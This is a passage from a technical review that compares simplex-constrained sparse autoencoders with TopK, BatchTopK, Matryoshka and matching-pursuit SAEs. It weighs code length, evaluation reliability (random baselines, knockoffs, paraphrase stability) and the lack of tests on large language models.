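Adapting the number of active atoms to the input can save much more. Suppose half of the activations need 16 atoms and the other half need 48. A TopK SAE has to use k = 48 for all of them, which takes 881 bits per activation. An adaptive encoder needs 317 bits for the first half and 881 for the second, or 599 on average, plus a few bits to encode the number of active atoms. This saves almost a third of the bits, but an encoder can adapt in this way without a simplex constraint.

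### Competitors that also adapt

Several SAEs, including JumpReLU and BatchTopK, already vary their number of active atoms. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) keeps TopK but penalises activity before the selection, so the code has fewer than k active atoms if fewer than k scores are then positive. Comparing simplex methods only with plain TopK therefore exaggerates what the simplex adds.

The closest match so far is between the Sparsemax SAE, which uses an average of 24 concepts per image, and BatchTopK with k = 24. By the same calculation as above, their codes take about 479 and 487 bits, and the 8-bit difference comes entirely from the sum rule. Since the Sparsemax SAE's codes are hardly any shorter, its large lead on photographs of food when only one concept is used suggests that its most frequent concepts carry more information about the class.

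Matryoshka SAEs (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) discourage a large dictionary from splitting every broad concept into narrow ones, which is also a risk with SpaDE. They train several nested dictionaries at once, so the first atoms have to reconstruct the activation on their own before later atoms add detail. On SAEBench, they did slightly worse than other SAEs on error and sparsity but clearly better at separating concepts. No published work compares them with SpaDE or the Sparsemax SAE.

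Matching pursuit changes the encoder instead. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, build an SAE called MP-SAE that chooses one atom at a time:

1. Find the atom with the largest dot product with the part of the activation that is still unexplained.
2. Use that dot product as the atom's coefficient and subtract its contribution.
3. Repeat for a fixed number of steps.

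Suppose the atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (3, 4). The dot products are 3, 4 and 5. Matching pursuit picks the third atom with a coefficient of 5, which reconstructs the activation exactly, and stops. A TopK encoder with k = 2 that used the same dot products would keep the 5 and the 4, so the reconstruction would be (3, 8). Training can reduce such overshooting, but choosing all the atoms at once remains difficult when they point in similar directions.

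Costa and colleagues compare MP-SAE with ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. With 1,000 atoms, MP-SAE had the lowest error across the sparsity levels they tested. With ten active atoms, its error kept falling as the dictionary grew, while the others levelled off. MP-SAE has half as many parameters because it has no separate encoder matrix, but it needs one pass through the dictionary for every atom it selects.

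These results come from the pixels of small images, so they don't show how MP-SAE performs on a language model. They do suggest another control for simplex methods. SpaDE and the Sparsemax SAE choose their weights in one step, whereas K-Deep Simplex refines them over many. If an iterative simplex encoder beats a one-step SAE, the improvement may come from the extra steps rather than the simplex constraint. Matching pursuit is therefore the natural baseline for K-Deep Simplex, because it is also iterative.

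Constrained dictionaries could also benefit from a better encoder. In the DINOv2 comparison by Fel and colleagues, RA-SAE has a coherence of 0.973 and TopK has 0.728. Coherence measures the similarity between the two most similar atoms, so RA-SAE has some near-duplicate atoms, which one-step encoders handle worst.

Brzozowski and Chung describe a second, new project that competes with the Archetypal SAE on stability as well. It requires the dot product of each atom with its encoder vector to equal one. They report better reconstruction, fewer dead atoms and more agreement between runs, without any extra settings to tune. These are their own results, and the method allows atoms to lie outside the hull of the data.

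### Are the measures themselves reliable?

Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random SAEs scored almost as well as fully trained ones, so a simplex method that beats an SAE by a few points on the same measures may not be a real improvement. Each comparison should include a random version of each design, such as a sparsemax encoder trained on frozen random vertices.

Enkhbayar (2025) points out in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* that among thousands of entries, some will correlate with any label by chance. To control for this, Enkhbayar builds a fake copy of each entry, called a knockoff, which has the same correlations with the other entries but no connection of its own to the label. An entry passes only if it predicts the label clearly better than its copy. Of the 512 most active entries of an SAE on Pythia-70M, 129 passed when the label was the sentiment of film reviews,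 with an expected share of false discoveries of at most 10%.

Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations goes too far, because an entry for past-tense verbs could be a good concept and have nothing to do with sentiment. The guarantee also assumes that knockoffs drawn from a bell-shaped distribution are good copies, which is doubtful for entries that are often exactly zero.

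The knockoff test would also fail on a complete simplex code. Each weight equals one minus the sum of the others, so a copy with the right correlations must be identical to the original, and no weight can score higher than its copy. Leaving out one vertex would fix this, but the results could then depend on which vertex is left out.

Most evaluations use ordinary text, so they don't show whether the same entries stay active when the wording changes slightly. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) replace one word with a synonym and compare the 20 most active entries before and after. Averaged over layers, about 11 of the 20 entries remain in the top 20 for SAEs on GPT-2, 16 for Llama 3.2 1B and 17 or 18 for Gemma 2 2B. Some of this instability comes from the model, since the predicted next token also changed for 21% of these edits.

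No one appears to have tested simplex codes on paraphrases. Sparsemax is smooth, in that two sets of weights are never further apart than their scores, while TopK and JumpReLU weights can jump when a score crosses the cut-off. But smoothness doesn't guarantee a stable list of top entries. ReLU is as smooth as sparsemax, and the GPT-2 SAE with the worst overlap used ReLU.

### Independent tests on large language models

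A brief search found no independent, direct comparison of a simplex method with SAEs on a large language model. Brzozowski and Chung come closest, but they used Pythia-160M, which is a small model, and tested only the constraint on the atoms.

The largest language model in published comparisons that use constrained weights is GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, and those results come from the inventors of the Sparsemax SAE. Two studies on larger models are related but don't answer the question. Levinson's search for simplices in Gemma-2-9B started from an SAE rather than comparing against one. Shafran and colleagues compared their regions with SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B, but their method doesn't constrain movement within a region.

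Such a test would take relatively little work, because SAEBench already provides ordinary SAEs of several types, sizes and sparsity levels for Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. Someone would only need to train SpaDE, the Sparsemax SAE and an Archetypal SAE on the same activations, adjust each to the same L0 values and run the same evaluations.
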